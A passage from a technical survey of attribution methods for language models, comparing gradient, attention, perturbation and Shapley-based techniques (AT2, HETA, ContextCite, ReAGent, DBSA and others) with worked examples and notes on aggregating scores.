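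Rollout has a further problem in text generators, where it favours early tokens. Every position in Abnar and Zuidema's model could attend to every other, but a position in a generator can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Suppose that an input has two tokens, and that in every layer the second divides its attention equally between the first and itself. After the identity matrix is mixed in, the second token has a weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the first token, which can attend only to itself. After L layers, the second token's share is 0.75 to the power L, or 0.56 after two layers and 0.03 after twelve. Rollout then gives the first token 97% of the importance, even though attention was divided equally in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout to such models.

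*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative model with the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1. AtMan, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, reached 73.7. On images, rollout gave large, spurious scores to the last two patches, possibly also because of the restriction on what each position can attend to.

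Rollout also ignores the model's output probabilities. The attention at a given position is the same whether the analyst asks about "barking" or "crying", so it cannot explain why the model preferred one word over the other. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal states develop.

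Bau Lab's notes summarise further evidence against attention as a measure of importance. In tests by Jain and Wallace, attention often failed to correlate with gradient-based importance, and very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. Raw attention is still useful for studying attention itself, such as checking whether a particular head attends to the previous token.

### Learning which attention heads to use

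Averaging also gives all heads equal weight, although they do different jobs. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked for the kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and listed his three distances. One head in layer 19 focused on those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 focused on apparently unrelated text. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

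Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the head's total attention to the source, averaged over the tokens of the output. To learn the coefficients, AT2 takes 2,000 training examples and removes a random half or so of the sources from each, 32 times over. It records how probable the original response is each time. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores of the remaining sources, added together, predict those probabilities as well as possible.

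Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes for each language model. After that, explaining a new output takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Methods that remove sources separately for each output needed at least 32 passes per output to do similarly well. At 32 passes each, explaining about 2,000 outputs takes as much computation as training AT2, so AT2 saves computation only for people who have many outputs to explain.

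Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also used it to find which intermediate thoughts a DeepSeek reasoning model's answer depended on. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient norm. It performed about as well when trained on a general dataset as when trained on examples from the task itself. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved answers to questions that came with many irrelevant passages.

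The tests measured how well the scores predict the effect of removing sources, which is what AT2 learns to predict. The results support using AT2 as a fast substitute for removal experiments. They don't show that attention weights explain a model without AT2's extra training, and the poor results for averaged attention on Phi-3.5-mini suggest that the weights don't.

### Gradients for a token, a distribution or confidence

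Jacobian Scopes, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes the target of the gradient instead of the path. A language model turns its input into a final vector y, from which it computes the logits of all vocabulary tokens. The Jacobian Jᵢ records how each number in y changes with each number in the embedding of token i. Computing it in full would take thousands of backward passes, so the method picks one direction v and measures only the change along it:

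sᵢ = ‖vᵀJᵢ‖

This takes a single backward pass. The direction determines what the scores explain.

| Variant | Direction v | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The output weights of a chosen token | That token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change to y alters the next-token probabilities most | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of y itself | The length of y, which controls how confident the model is |

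Semantic Scope is another name for the gradient norm of a logit. In one example, Llama-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended on the word "Columbia", and its prediction that they were "conservative" depended on "the South".

Fisher Scope needs a detour because the obvious approach fails. The difference between the original distribution and a changed one is zero when nothing has changed, and it can only grow from there. That makes the starting point a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore use the curvature at that point, which they can calculate directly from the output probabilities p and the output weights W:

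Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

We set v to the direction of strongest curvature. Using 256 directions instead of one takes 256 times as many backward passes, and it improved the results only marginally.

Temperature Scope relies on the fact that a longer y multiplies all the logits by a larger number, which sharpens the distribution just as a lower temperature does.

Liu and colleagues compared the variants with older methods on six small models. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. The Scopes won in 10 of the 12 settings, often narrowly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 predicted the last word of a passage, Fisher Scope scored 1.17, input times gradient 1.12, Integrated Gradients 0.69 and random removal 0.23 (higher is better).

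Integrated Gradients did surprisingly badly, even though it used 20 points on the path. It clearly beat input times gradient in only one of the 12 settings, translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, where it also beat all three Scopes. Completeness and extra computation evidently do not guarantee a better ranking. The Scopes have no sign, and they describe only small changes around the actual input, so saturation can still hide an important token.

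### Adding second-order effects

HETA tries to capture what a gradient misses by adding curvature. In the product example above, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero for both inputs, but moving them together to (1, 3) raises the output by 3. The second derivatives, which form a table called the Hessian, do register that interaction. HETA combines them with two other quantities:

score(i) = Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γKᵢ)

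- Mᵢ is a version of attention rollout that follows only routes ending at the explained token and also takes into account the size of the information each position passes on. These values add up to one.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the token's log-probability with respect to the embedding of input token i.
- Kᵢ measures how far the next-token distribution shifts when input token i is masked.

The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments. Curvature does not help in a completely flat region, where the second derivatives are also zero. Detecting influence there depends on the masking term, because it makes a large change to the input instead of an infinitesimal one.

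HETA led every comparison in its paper, but its lead depends heavily on the test. Soft-NC perturbs the input according to the importance scores and measures how the output distribution shifts. On this test, with the model GPT-J and one dataset, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method 2.05. On a conventional deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. The paper also reports scores between 4.25 and 5.10 on a measure of how much importance falls on relevant text rather than on a distractor. Those scores are hard to interpret because the measure, as the paper defines it, cannot exceed 1.

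A more informative experiment measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell when the internal contributions of individual tokens were replaced with those from a reference run. In GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated with these drops at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for gradients. Removing HETA's attention-based factor M lowered its correlation to 0.53. Attention seems to be a poor explanation by itself but useful for filtering other evidence.

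The curvature term, which uses the Hessian that the method is named after, appears to matter least. In a separate test on four models, removing it worsened results less than removing the masking term or the attention factor, on all six measures. On one of these measures, the five top-ranked tokens included relevant evidence 86% of the time with the full method, 77% without the curvature term, 73% without the masking term and 70% without the attention factor.

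Curvature is also slow to compute. With inputs of 2,048 tokens, HETA took 1,280 seconds per 1,000 examples on GPT-J. Approximating the Hessian and processing the text in overlapping windows cut this to 610 seconds, and the deletion score fell only from 0.60 to 0.59. However, windows can miss connections between distant parts of a text.

### What each method costs

| Method | Computation for one explained token | What the scores add up to |
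|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | One forward and one backward pass | Nothing in particular |
| Input times gradient | One forward and one backward pass | The change in output, if the model is linear |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | The change from the baseline, if the output has no jumps |
| Averaged attention | One forward pass that saves the weights | One |
| Attention rollout | The same, plus one matrix product per layer | One |
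| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | Nothing in particular |
| Jacobian Scopes | One forward and one backward pass | Nothing in particular |
| HETA | Second derivatives, plus one masked run per input token | Nothing in particular |

A full attribution matrix repeats this computation for each generated token. For a 500-token answer, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 25,000 backward passes, and input times gradient takes 500. If one distribution for the whole answer is enough, the analyst can use the answer's summed log-probability as the target score. Integrated Gradients then takes 50 backward passes and input times gradient takes one, though each pass covers the full prompt and answer.

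Memory can be the tighter limit. Computing gradients requires keeping intermediate results from the forward pass, and saving attention weights takes memory that grows with the square of the input length. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention doesn't store the full matrix of weights, so an analyst who wants them has to recompute them or switch to a slower implementation.

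## Computing importance by changing the input

Analysts can also measure importance by changing part of the input and running the model again. Most of these methods need no gradients or attention weights. Some need the probability of the answer and others only its text, so they can work with commercial models whose weights are private. However, they usually take many runs, and the changed inputs may be unlike any text the model normally handles.

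### Removing one token at a time

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out or erasure, removes a single token and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

sᵢ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without i)

A token's importance score is the drop in the answer's log-probability when that token is removed from the prompt. If an answer has a log-probability of −4 with the full prompt, −9 without "France" and −4.2 without "The", then "France" scores 5 and "The" scores 0.2. A token's score is negative if removing it makes the answer more likely. Scoring a prompt of N tokens takes N + 1 runs, one with the full prompt and one for each removed token.

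The method fails when two tokens carry the same information. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If "doctor" is missing, the model can infer a doctor from "patient", and if "patient" is missing, it can infer a patient from "doctor". Both words therefore get low scores, and "his" gets the highest score in the prompt.

Some invented numbers show how this happens:

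| Words left in the prompt | Log-probability of the story |
|---|---|
| "doctor" and "patient" | −10 |
| only "doctor" | −11 |
| only "patient" | −11 |
| neither | −30 |

Occlusion gives each word a score of 1, because it only ever removes one of them. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 20.

### Shapley values

Shapley values fix this by testing each token alongside different combinations of the others. When neither word is in the prompt, adding "doctor" raises the log-probability by 19, and then adding "patient" raises it by 1. If "patient" is added first, it raises the log-probability by 19 and "doctor" raises it by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each word a score of 10, and the scores add up to the full difference of 20.

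For N tokens, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the target score when only the tokens in S are present. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

A Shapley value does not show why a token matters. Suppose the story's log-probability was −30 unless both words were present. Each word would again get a Shapley value of 10, but occlusion would give each one 20. Comparing the two methods therefore helps to distinguish words that duplicate each other from words that depend on each other.

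Each added token doubles the length of the exact calculation, so software estimates the result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two common estimators. Shapley Values Sampling averages over a random selection of cases, and KernelSHAP uses a linear regression to find the scores of all tokens at once. KernelSHAP comes from the SHAP framework. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) explains that SHAP combined Shapley values with LIME. LIME makes many random changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results.

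Shapley scores add up to the output for the full input minus the output for an empty one. With a chat model, the analyst has to decide what counts as empty, such as a message with no words or one filled with placeholder tokens. This choice affects the scores much as the baseline does in Integrated Gradients.

TokenSHAP applies the idea to generated text. As *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes it, the method drops random sets of tokens, generates a response to each shortened prompt, and compares it with the original response. If a coding request without the word "sort" no longer produces code that sorts, "sort" gets a high score. The comparison uses TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so a paraphrase of the original response counts as different. Generating new responses also introduces the random variation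 that Naudot and colleagues warn about.

### Searching for a set of tokens

Chang and colleagues address the doctor and patient problem with a different method, which they later renamed JoPA. It looks for the k tokens that lower the probability of the answer most when removed together. A 100-token prompt has 161,700 possible sets of three tokens, too many to test one by one.

The search first computes gradients once to estimate how strongly the answer depends on each token, then masks the k tokens with the largest gradients. Next, it repeatedly picks one masked and one unmasked token, with odds that depend on the gradients, and swaps them. It keeps each swap that further lowers the probability of the original answer and undoes the others.

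Chang and colleagues tested sets of three tokens on Llama-2. On a dataset of news texts, masking the tokens that JoPA chose cut the probability of the original answer to 60% of its value on average, compared with 91% for the three that occlusion ranked highest. This measure favours JoPA, which searches for the tokens whose masking minimises that probability. The gap was smaller when the model wrote new answers, whose similarity to the originals was 0.84 after JoPA's masking and 0.90 after occlusion's.

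JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while occlusion took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. But Chang and colleagues timed a version of occlusion that they say rebuilds the output token by token. Re-scoring a stored answer instead would take only one forward pass for each removed token, which would probably remove much of the difference.

JoPA needs gradients, and the user has to choose k in advance. It returns a set of tokens without scores, so it cannot produce an importance distribution by itself.

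### ReAGent step by step

ReAGent explains one generated token at a time, using only the model's next-token probabilities. The algorithm of Zhao and Shan runs as follows:

1. Give every preceding token a random starting score.
2. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the token being explained is still among the model's three most likely predictions, stop.
3. Otherwise, restore the original text and pick 30% of its tokens at random.
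4. Replace them with tokens suggested by RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps in text.
5. Calculate Δp, the fall in the probability of the explained token.
6. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens, lower all the others by the same amount, and return to step 2.

The amount in step 6 is

log [ (1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp) ]

ReAGent adds it to the running total of each replaced token and subtracts it from the totals of the other tokens. A softmax then turns the totals into positive shares that sum to one.

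For example, the four tokens "capital of France is" might be followed by "Paris" and start with equal shares of importance. If ReAGent replaces "France" and the probability of "Paris" falls by 0.2, the update is log(1.2 / 0.8) = 0.405.

| Token | Starting share | Change in total | Exponential of the total | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.25 | −0.405 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| of | 0.25 | −0.405 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
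| France | 0.25 | +0.405 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| is | 0.25 | −0.405 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Suppose the next step replaces "of" and the probability of "Paris" rises by 0.2, which means "of" counted against the answer. Its total falls to −0.81 and its share to 0.09. The softmax cannot show a negative contribution, so "of" looks unimportant.

The shares also depend on how long the algorithm runs. If it had replaced "France" a second time with the same result, the share of "France" would have risen from 0.43 to 0.63, and a third replacement would have raised it to 0.79. A share of 0.79 does not mean that "France" supplied 79% of the probability.

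ReAGent gives the same credit to all tokens replaced in the same step, so it needs many random selections to separate them. However, any two tokens are replaced together in about 9% of steps, so the method can detect that the story changes when "doctor" and "patient" both disappear.

Zhao and Shan repeat the procedure with three random seeds and average the results, leaving out runs that reach a maximum number of steps. The average run took 108 to 364 steps across the six models they tested, and 3,126 to 4,878 when random vocabulary tokens replaced RoBERTa's suggestions. Each step needs two forward passes, one for the changed text and one for the stopping test, so three runs with RoBERTa take roughly 650 to 2,200 passes for each generated token. The inputs averaged 35 to 50 tokens, so occlusion would have needed about 50 passes at most.

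### Adding noise to the embeddings

Replacing a word is a large change, and its size varies because some replacements are much closer to the original than others. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a limited amount of random noise to the token embeddings. For example, the model continues the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" with "basketball". For each token separately, Noiser searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves "basketball" as the top prediction.

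Suppose "James" can take a noise level of 0.2 and every other token more than that. Noiser then adds noise at level 0.2 to each token in turn and records the fall in the probability of "basketball":

sᵢ = p(basketball | original input) − p(basketball | input with noise on token i)

Using the smallest limit for every token makes the scores comparable and keeps the prediction from changing. But if one token's limit is very small, all tokens receive very little noise, and the others may score close to zero even when they matter.

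The search for each token takes 10 steps, each halving the range of possible noise levels. Halving finds the right limit only if the prediction changes once and stays changed as the noise grows, which is not guaranteed. Noiser also uses 10 different noise vectors. It therefore needs about 20 forward passes per input token if the search runs once, or 110 if it runs again for every noise vector.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues argue that Noiser's bounded noise keeps the input within the range the model was trained on. This is only partly convincing because the noisy embedding corresponds to no word, even if an unchanged prediction shows that the model can handle it. Noiser also needs access to the embeddings, which commercial services do not normally give.

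### Fitting a linear model to many removals

When the prompt contains long documents, users often care more about sentences than about tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the documents into sources, usually sentences, and estimate the effect of all of them together. ContextCite first makes a set of shortened prompts, keeping or dropping each source at random with equal odds. For each prompt, it computes the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), because a straight line fits an unbounded number better than one confined between 0 and 1. It then fits the model

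predicted value = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sources and vⱼ is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wⱼ is the importance score of source j.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite estimated a weight for each sentence from only 32 shortened prompts. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes nonzero weights. This works when only a few sources matter. Here two sentences were responsible for most of the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects.

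The linear model fits less well when sources duplicate each other. Fitted without the penalty to all four cases in the doctor and patient table, it gives each word a weight of 10, the same as the Shapley value, but its prediction for each case is off by 4.5. The analyst can detect a poor fit by testing the model on removals that were not used to fit it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two models on question answering and summaries. With 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion, averaged attention, gradient norms and a comparison of sentence meanings. In more than 95% of the attacks they tested, ContextCite also gave the malicious instruction hidden in a document the highest score of any source.

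A high score means that a source led the model to its statement, whether or not the source supports that statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should give the misread sentence a high score, while a search for supporting evidence could miss it.

The procedure also works on single tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it that way as one of the comparisons for AT2, their attention-based method.

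### Text outputs and long inputs

ContextCite needs the probability of the answer. MExGen, from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, also works when a service returns only text. It generates an answer to each changed prompt and uses a scalarizer, a function that turns the difference from the original answer into a number. The options include the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, BERTScore, and a separate model's estimate of whether one text implies the other. Another option, BARTScore, measures how probable the original answer is under a separate model given the new answer. Of the text-only options, BERTScore gave importance scores closest to those based on log-probability.

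For long inputs, MExGen first scores paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the highest-ranked sentences into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of units. In a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, removing every word in turn takes 1,000 runs. Removing each sentence in turn, then splitting only the top two into words and repeating the process, takes 128 runs, 40 for the original sentences and 88 for the remaining 38 sentences and 50 words.

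MExGen never splits a sentence that initially scores low. If a document states a fact in two sentences, removing either one may not change the output, so MExGen could miss both. Scoring larger units such as paragraphs first reduces this risk only when both sentences are in the same paragraph.

MExGen can score the units with several algorithms, including plain occlusion, L-SHAP and C-LIME. L-SHAP computes a limited version of the Shapley value by removing only units near the one it is scoring, so it cannot detect duplicates that are far apart. C-LIME fits a linear model like ContextCite's, but it changes only a few units at a time and limits the number of runs in proportion to the number of units, for example to ten runs per unit. Standard LIME uses thousands of runs by default, however short the text.

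C-LIME did best or tied for best in four of the five combinations of model and dataset in the paper's removal tests. The choice between C-LIME and occlusion sometimes made little difference. With a small summarisation model on BBC-style news, removing the top-ranked text scored 14.7 with C-LIME, 14.1 with occlusion and 10.7 with PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP library. With the larger Flan-UL2, occlusion did worse than PartitionSHAP on both summarisation datasets.

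### Models that return only sampled text

When a model samples its text, its answer can change even if the input stays the same, so a single new answer is weak evidence that a change to the input mattered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore compare groups of answers in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, using a method they call Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA).

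To score a word, DBSA swaps it for a close neighbour in meaning, such as a synonym proposed by GPT-4. The published code samples 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the changed one. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. DBSA then calculates the energy distance:

E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one. B is the average distance among the original answers, and C among the new ones. If A is 0.30 and both B and C are 0.20, the score is 0.20. If A is also 0.20, answers from different groups differ no more than answers within a group, so the score is zero.

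A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It shuffles the 80 answers into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the energy distance is at least as large as the real one. DBSA averages the scores and p-values over several synonyms and over repeated occurrences of the word.

In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues took as a sign that the model was stable. Users who test every word in a long prompt should correct for the number of tests, because at the usual threshold of 0.05 about one irrelevant word in 20 will look significant by chance.

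DBSA measures sensitivity to small changes in wording, which is not the same as importance. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" should barely change a story, so "doctor" gets a low score even if the story depends on it. A high score is more informative. If replacing a word in a patient's notes with a synonym changes the recommended treatment, the hospital has found a problem worth investigating.

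The method also requires generating many answers. A prompt with 100 different words and three synonyms for each has 300 changed versions. With the original, that makes 301 prompts, or 12,040 answers at 40 per prompt. The observational method of Rezaee and colleagues avoids these queries by training two networks in advance. The first learns to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. It then guides the training of the second, which picks out the relevant prompt sentences.

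### Scores that never involve the model

*VISTA* goes further and leaves out the language model altogether. Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, represent each word by a GloVe vector, a fixed list of 50 numbers learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. They add up the vectors of all words in the prompt, remove one word, and compare the two sums. The importance score is the product of three numbers:

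- the change in direction, (1 − cos θ) / 2, where θ is the angle between the sums;
- the change in length, divided by the original length;
- a total over the 50 dimensions that gives more weight to those where the word pulls against the rest of the prompt.

This method takes very little computation, but it does not explain an output. The calculation does not use the output, so a word gets the same score whether the model answers correctly, makes something up or refuses, and every language model gets the same map for the same prompt. Word order has no effect either, because a sum is the same in any order, so the words in "the dog bit the man" get the same scores as in "the man bit the dog". Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that fixed vectors ignore context and that the method does not model interactions between words.

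The scores in the paper's worked example also cannot come from its formulas. The example scores the sentence "The AI system processes natural language effectively" and gives "AI" 10.60 and "The" 0.0018. Five of the seven words have a direction score above 0.5, which means that removing any one of them would turn the sum by more than 90 degrees. Each of these five would have to contribute more than the sum's full length in the sum's direction. But the contributions of all seven words must add up to exactly that length, and by the paper's figures the other two are also positive, so they cannot offset the excess.

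An optional extra model predicts each word's rank from the same measurements and the word's position in the prompt. It is trained on the rankings that the formula produced, so it adds no information about how a language model behaves. VISTA might be useful for quickly picking out the content words of a prompt, but its maps should not be presented as explanations of an answer.

### How many runs each method takes

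| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Probability of the answer | One per token or sentence, plus one |
| Exact Shapley values | Probability of the answer | 2 to the power N for N tokens |
| JoPA | Gradients | One backward pass, plus one forward pass per swap |
| ReAGent | Next-token probabilities | About 650 to 2,200 per generated token |
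| Noiser | Embeddings and next-token probabilities | About 20 to 110 per input token, for each generated token |
| ContextCite | Probability of the answer | 32 to 256 |
| MExGen with C-LIME | Text or probabilities | About 10 per unit at each level |
| DBSA | Text | 40 answers per version of the prompt |
| VISTA | Nothing | None |

A run that re-scores a stored answer takes one forward pass, whatever the answer's length. DBSA takes more computation per run because it has to generate each answer token by token, up to 256 tokens in its experiments.

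*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for occlusion by scoring groups of sources before individual ones and by using a smaller model. The smaller model can either compute the scores itself or discard unpromising sources so that the large model has fewer to test. Both shortcuts lose some accuracy, and the smaller model may rely on different sources than the large one.

### Unnatural inputs

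With any method that removes text from a prompt, the model may react to the damage rather than to the missing information. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a widely used attribution library, gives the example of a Florida city whose name begins with "Palm". Changing only that token probably produces a name that no Florida city has, and the output may shift for that reason alone. Captum therefore lets users define the units of text themselves, so they can replace the whole city name with another.

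Deleting a token also moves every later token forward and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the text as it is and preventing the model from attending to the chosen tokens. But *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that, on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, blocking attention, deleting tokens and using neutral placeholders all frequently produced inputs that counted as out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's usual inputs, while replacements written by a separate editing model did not.

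Natural replacements cause a different problem, which Pham, Bui and colleagues found in Input Marginalization (*Double Trouble*, 2021). This method removes a word, uses the language model BERT to predict what could fill the gap, and averages the classifier's output over the predictions, weighted by their probability. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost entirely the classifier's output for the original sentence. Measured as a difference in probability, the score of "hot" can be at most 0.0003, no matter how much the classifier relies on it. When Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones, such words still scored close to zero.

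ReAGent may suffer from the same effect. If RoBERTa puts the original word back, the probability does not change, and the step gives no evidence of the word's importance. A low score for "hot" may reflect that the word adds no information to its context, but it does not show whether the model used the word.

On three classification datasets, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that Input Marginalization was better than deleting the word. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy only slightly, so replacing it instead could not help much. LIME, which removes about half the words at once, did improve with BERT's replacements when they tested it by retraining classifiers without the highlighted words. Natural replacements thus seem most useful when a method removes a lot of text. ContextCite also drops about half of its sources, but it drops whole sentences, so the remaining text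 is usually still grammatical.

Another remedy is to change the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) trained classifiers on texts with missing tokens, which made such texts much more familiar to them, however the tokens were removed. It recommends this training for any model that will be explained by removing tokens. Retraining is rarely practical for a language model already in use, and the scores would then describe the retrained model instead of the one that generated the answer.

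## Combining scores into one distribution over the prompt

An attribution method usually returns far too many values to plot. With a 12-token prompt, a 5-token answer and 4,096 numbers in each embedding, a gradient method produces 12 × 5 × 4,096 = 245,760 values for the prompt alone. The analyst has to reduce these to about a dozen scores. Sarti and colleagues call this step "fundamental but often overlooked", and every stage can change which words rank highest.

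### From embedding dimensions to words

Gradient methods give each token one value per embedding dimension. Suppose a token has only two dimensions, which contribute +0.5 and −0.5.

| Way of combining +0.5 and −0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum or mean | 0 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 0.71 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 |

The score of 0 is correct if the analyst wants the token's net effect on the target score, while the score of 1 shows how strongly its dimensions acted, even though their effects opposed each other. With Integrated Gradients, the plain sum also preserves completeness, meaning that all scores add up to the change in output. The L2 norm loses both the sign and completeness, so its scores can still rank tokens, but each score no longer accounts for a definite part of the output. Sarti and colleagues used the L2 norm for all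 three gradient methods in their study of gender bias in translation.

The same choice comes up when a word consists of several tokens. Suppose the six pieces of "Elabdellaoui" score 0.05 each and a one-piece word scores 0.2. Adding up the pieces gives the name 0.3 and puts it first, while taking their mean or maximum gives it 0.05 and puts it second. If the scores are additive, the sum is the better choice, because the name's contribution is the total of what its pieces contributed, though summing favours rare names and other words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. By default, Inseq's *aggregation functions* use the score of the piece with the largest absolute score, so users who want sums have to select them. For the probability of a generated word, the same code multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, as the chain rule requires.

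In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) take the absolute value of every score between an input token and an answer token. For each input token, they add up these values over the answer, then add up the totals for the tokens that make up each word. They leave out the tokens of the instruction template. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling and counts a strong influence in either direction as important.

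This suits their purpose, which is to show a model the five most influential words so that it can revise its explanation of its own answer. It would be misleading in a map of the evidence for an answer, because a word that scores −0.5 would look the same as one that scores +0.5. The order of the steps also matters. In the example above, taking absolute values before adding gives 1, while adding first gives 0. A caption that mentions absolute values should therefore specify whether the analyst took them before or after adding.

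### From words to sentences

Sentences differ in length much more than words do, so the method of combining scores matters more for sentences. The table compares three sentences under four methods.

| | 4 tokens, 0.2 each | 16 tokens, 0.2 each | 16 tokens, one at 0.8 and the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
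| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The sum favours long sentences. The mean removes that advantage but can understate a single decisive word, such as a date in a long sentence about a meeting. The maximum keeps the date's high score, but it also keeps a single high score caused by noise.

To score one sentence's influence on another, Walker and Ewetz average all the scores between the tokens of the two sentences. Perturbation methods can avoid the problem by removing a whole sentence at once, as Walker and Ewetz do. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces influence through long conversations. It scores each sentence as a unit, to reduce the noise from attention spikes on punctuation, and then gives each turn its highest sentence score.

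Dividing by the square root of the length is a compromise from Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, who apply it to the absolute scores of tokens in a model's reasoning. They add a second number for each segment:

consistency = |sum of the scores| / sum of the absolute scores

The ratio is 1 if all token scores in a segment have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely, as +0.5 and −0.5 do. Wang and colleagues think very high consistency often indicates shallow reasoning, but this is a speculative interpretation of a simple ratio. The ratio is also useful for prompts, because readers can use it to spot sentences that score near zero but contain strong influences in both directions.

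Analysts sometimes turn sentence scores into token scores. Pan, Liu and colleagues did this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) to make three slow perturbation methods practical on long texts. They removed one sentence at a time and gave its score to every token in it. The resulting map has a value for each token but doesn't show differences within a sentence. Summing these token scores gives a 20-token sentence 20 times its measured score.

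### From many generated tokens to one answer

For an answer of several tokens, the method returns one row of scores per generated token, and the analyst has to merge the rows. The result depends on whether the analyst normalises the rows before or after adding them up. Here is a case with two prompt tokens and two generated tokens:

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for generated token 1 | 8 | 2 |
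| Scores for generated token 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the raw rows | 8.1 (74%) | 2.9 (26%) |
| Average of the normalised rows | 45% | 55% |

With raw sums, prompt token 1 is almost three times as important as prompt token 2. If the analyst first divides each row by its total, the rows become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and prompt token 2 is more important.

Summing raw scores makes sense when they are changes in log-probability, because the log-probability of the answer is itself a sum over its tokens. If the prompt changed the first generated token's log-probability ten times as much as the second's, the first token counts ten times as much. The second could be a full stop or the end of a name, which the model would have written almost regardless of the prompt, and normalising each token's scores before summing would give it the same weight as the key word of the answer. Normalising is still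 safer when the scores for different generated tokens are not on a common scale, for instance when a few tokens have huge gradients for reasons unrelated to the content.

Explaining only the last token avoids merging scores but loses information. When Pan and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several passages, the share of relevant tokens ranked in the top 10% fell from 38% to 16%.

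The usual procedure for a whole answer, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, scores each explained token, discards the importance given to generated tokens, and adds up what remains on the prompt. Many analysts then rescale the result to 100%. If two prompt tokens received 0.06 and 0.04 and the generated prefix received 0.90, the final plot shows 60% and 40%. Readers can't tell from the plot that 90% of the importance was discarded, so the caption should give that share.

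### Attention sinks and other skipped tokens

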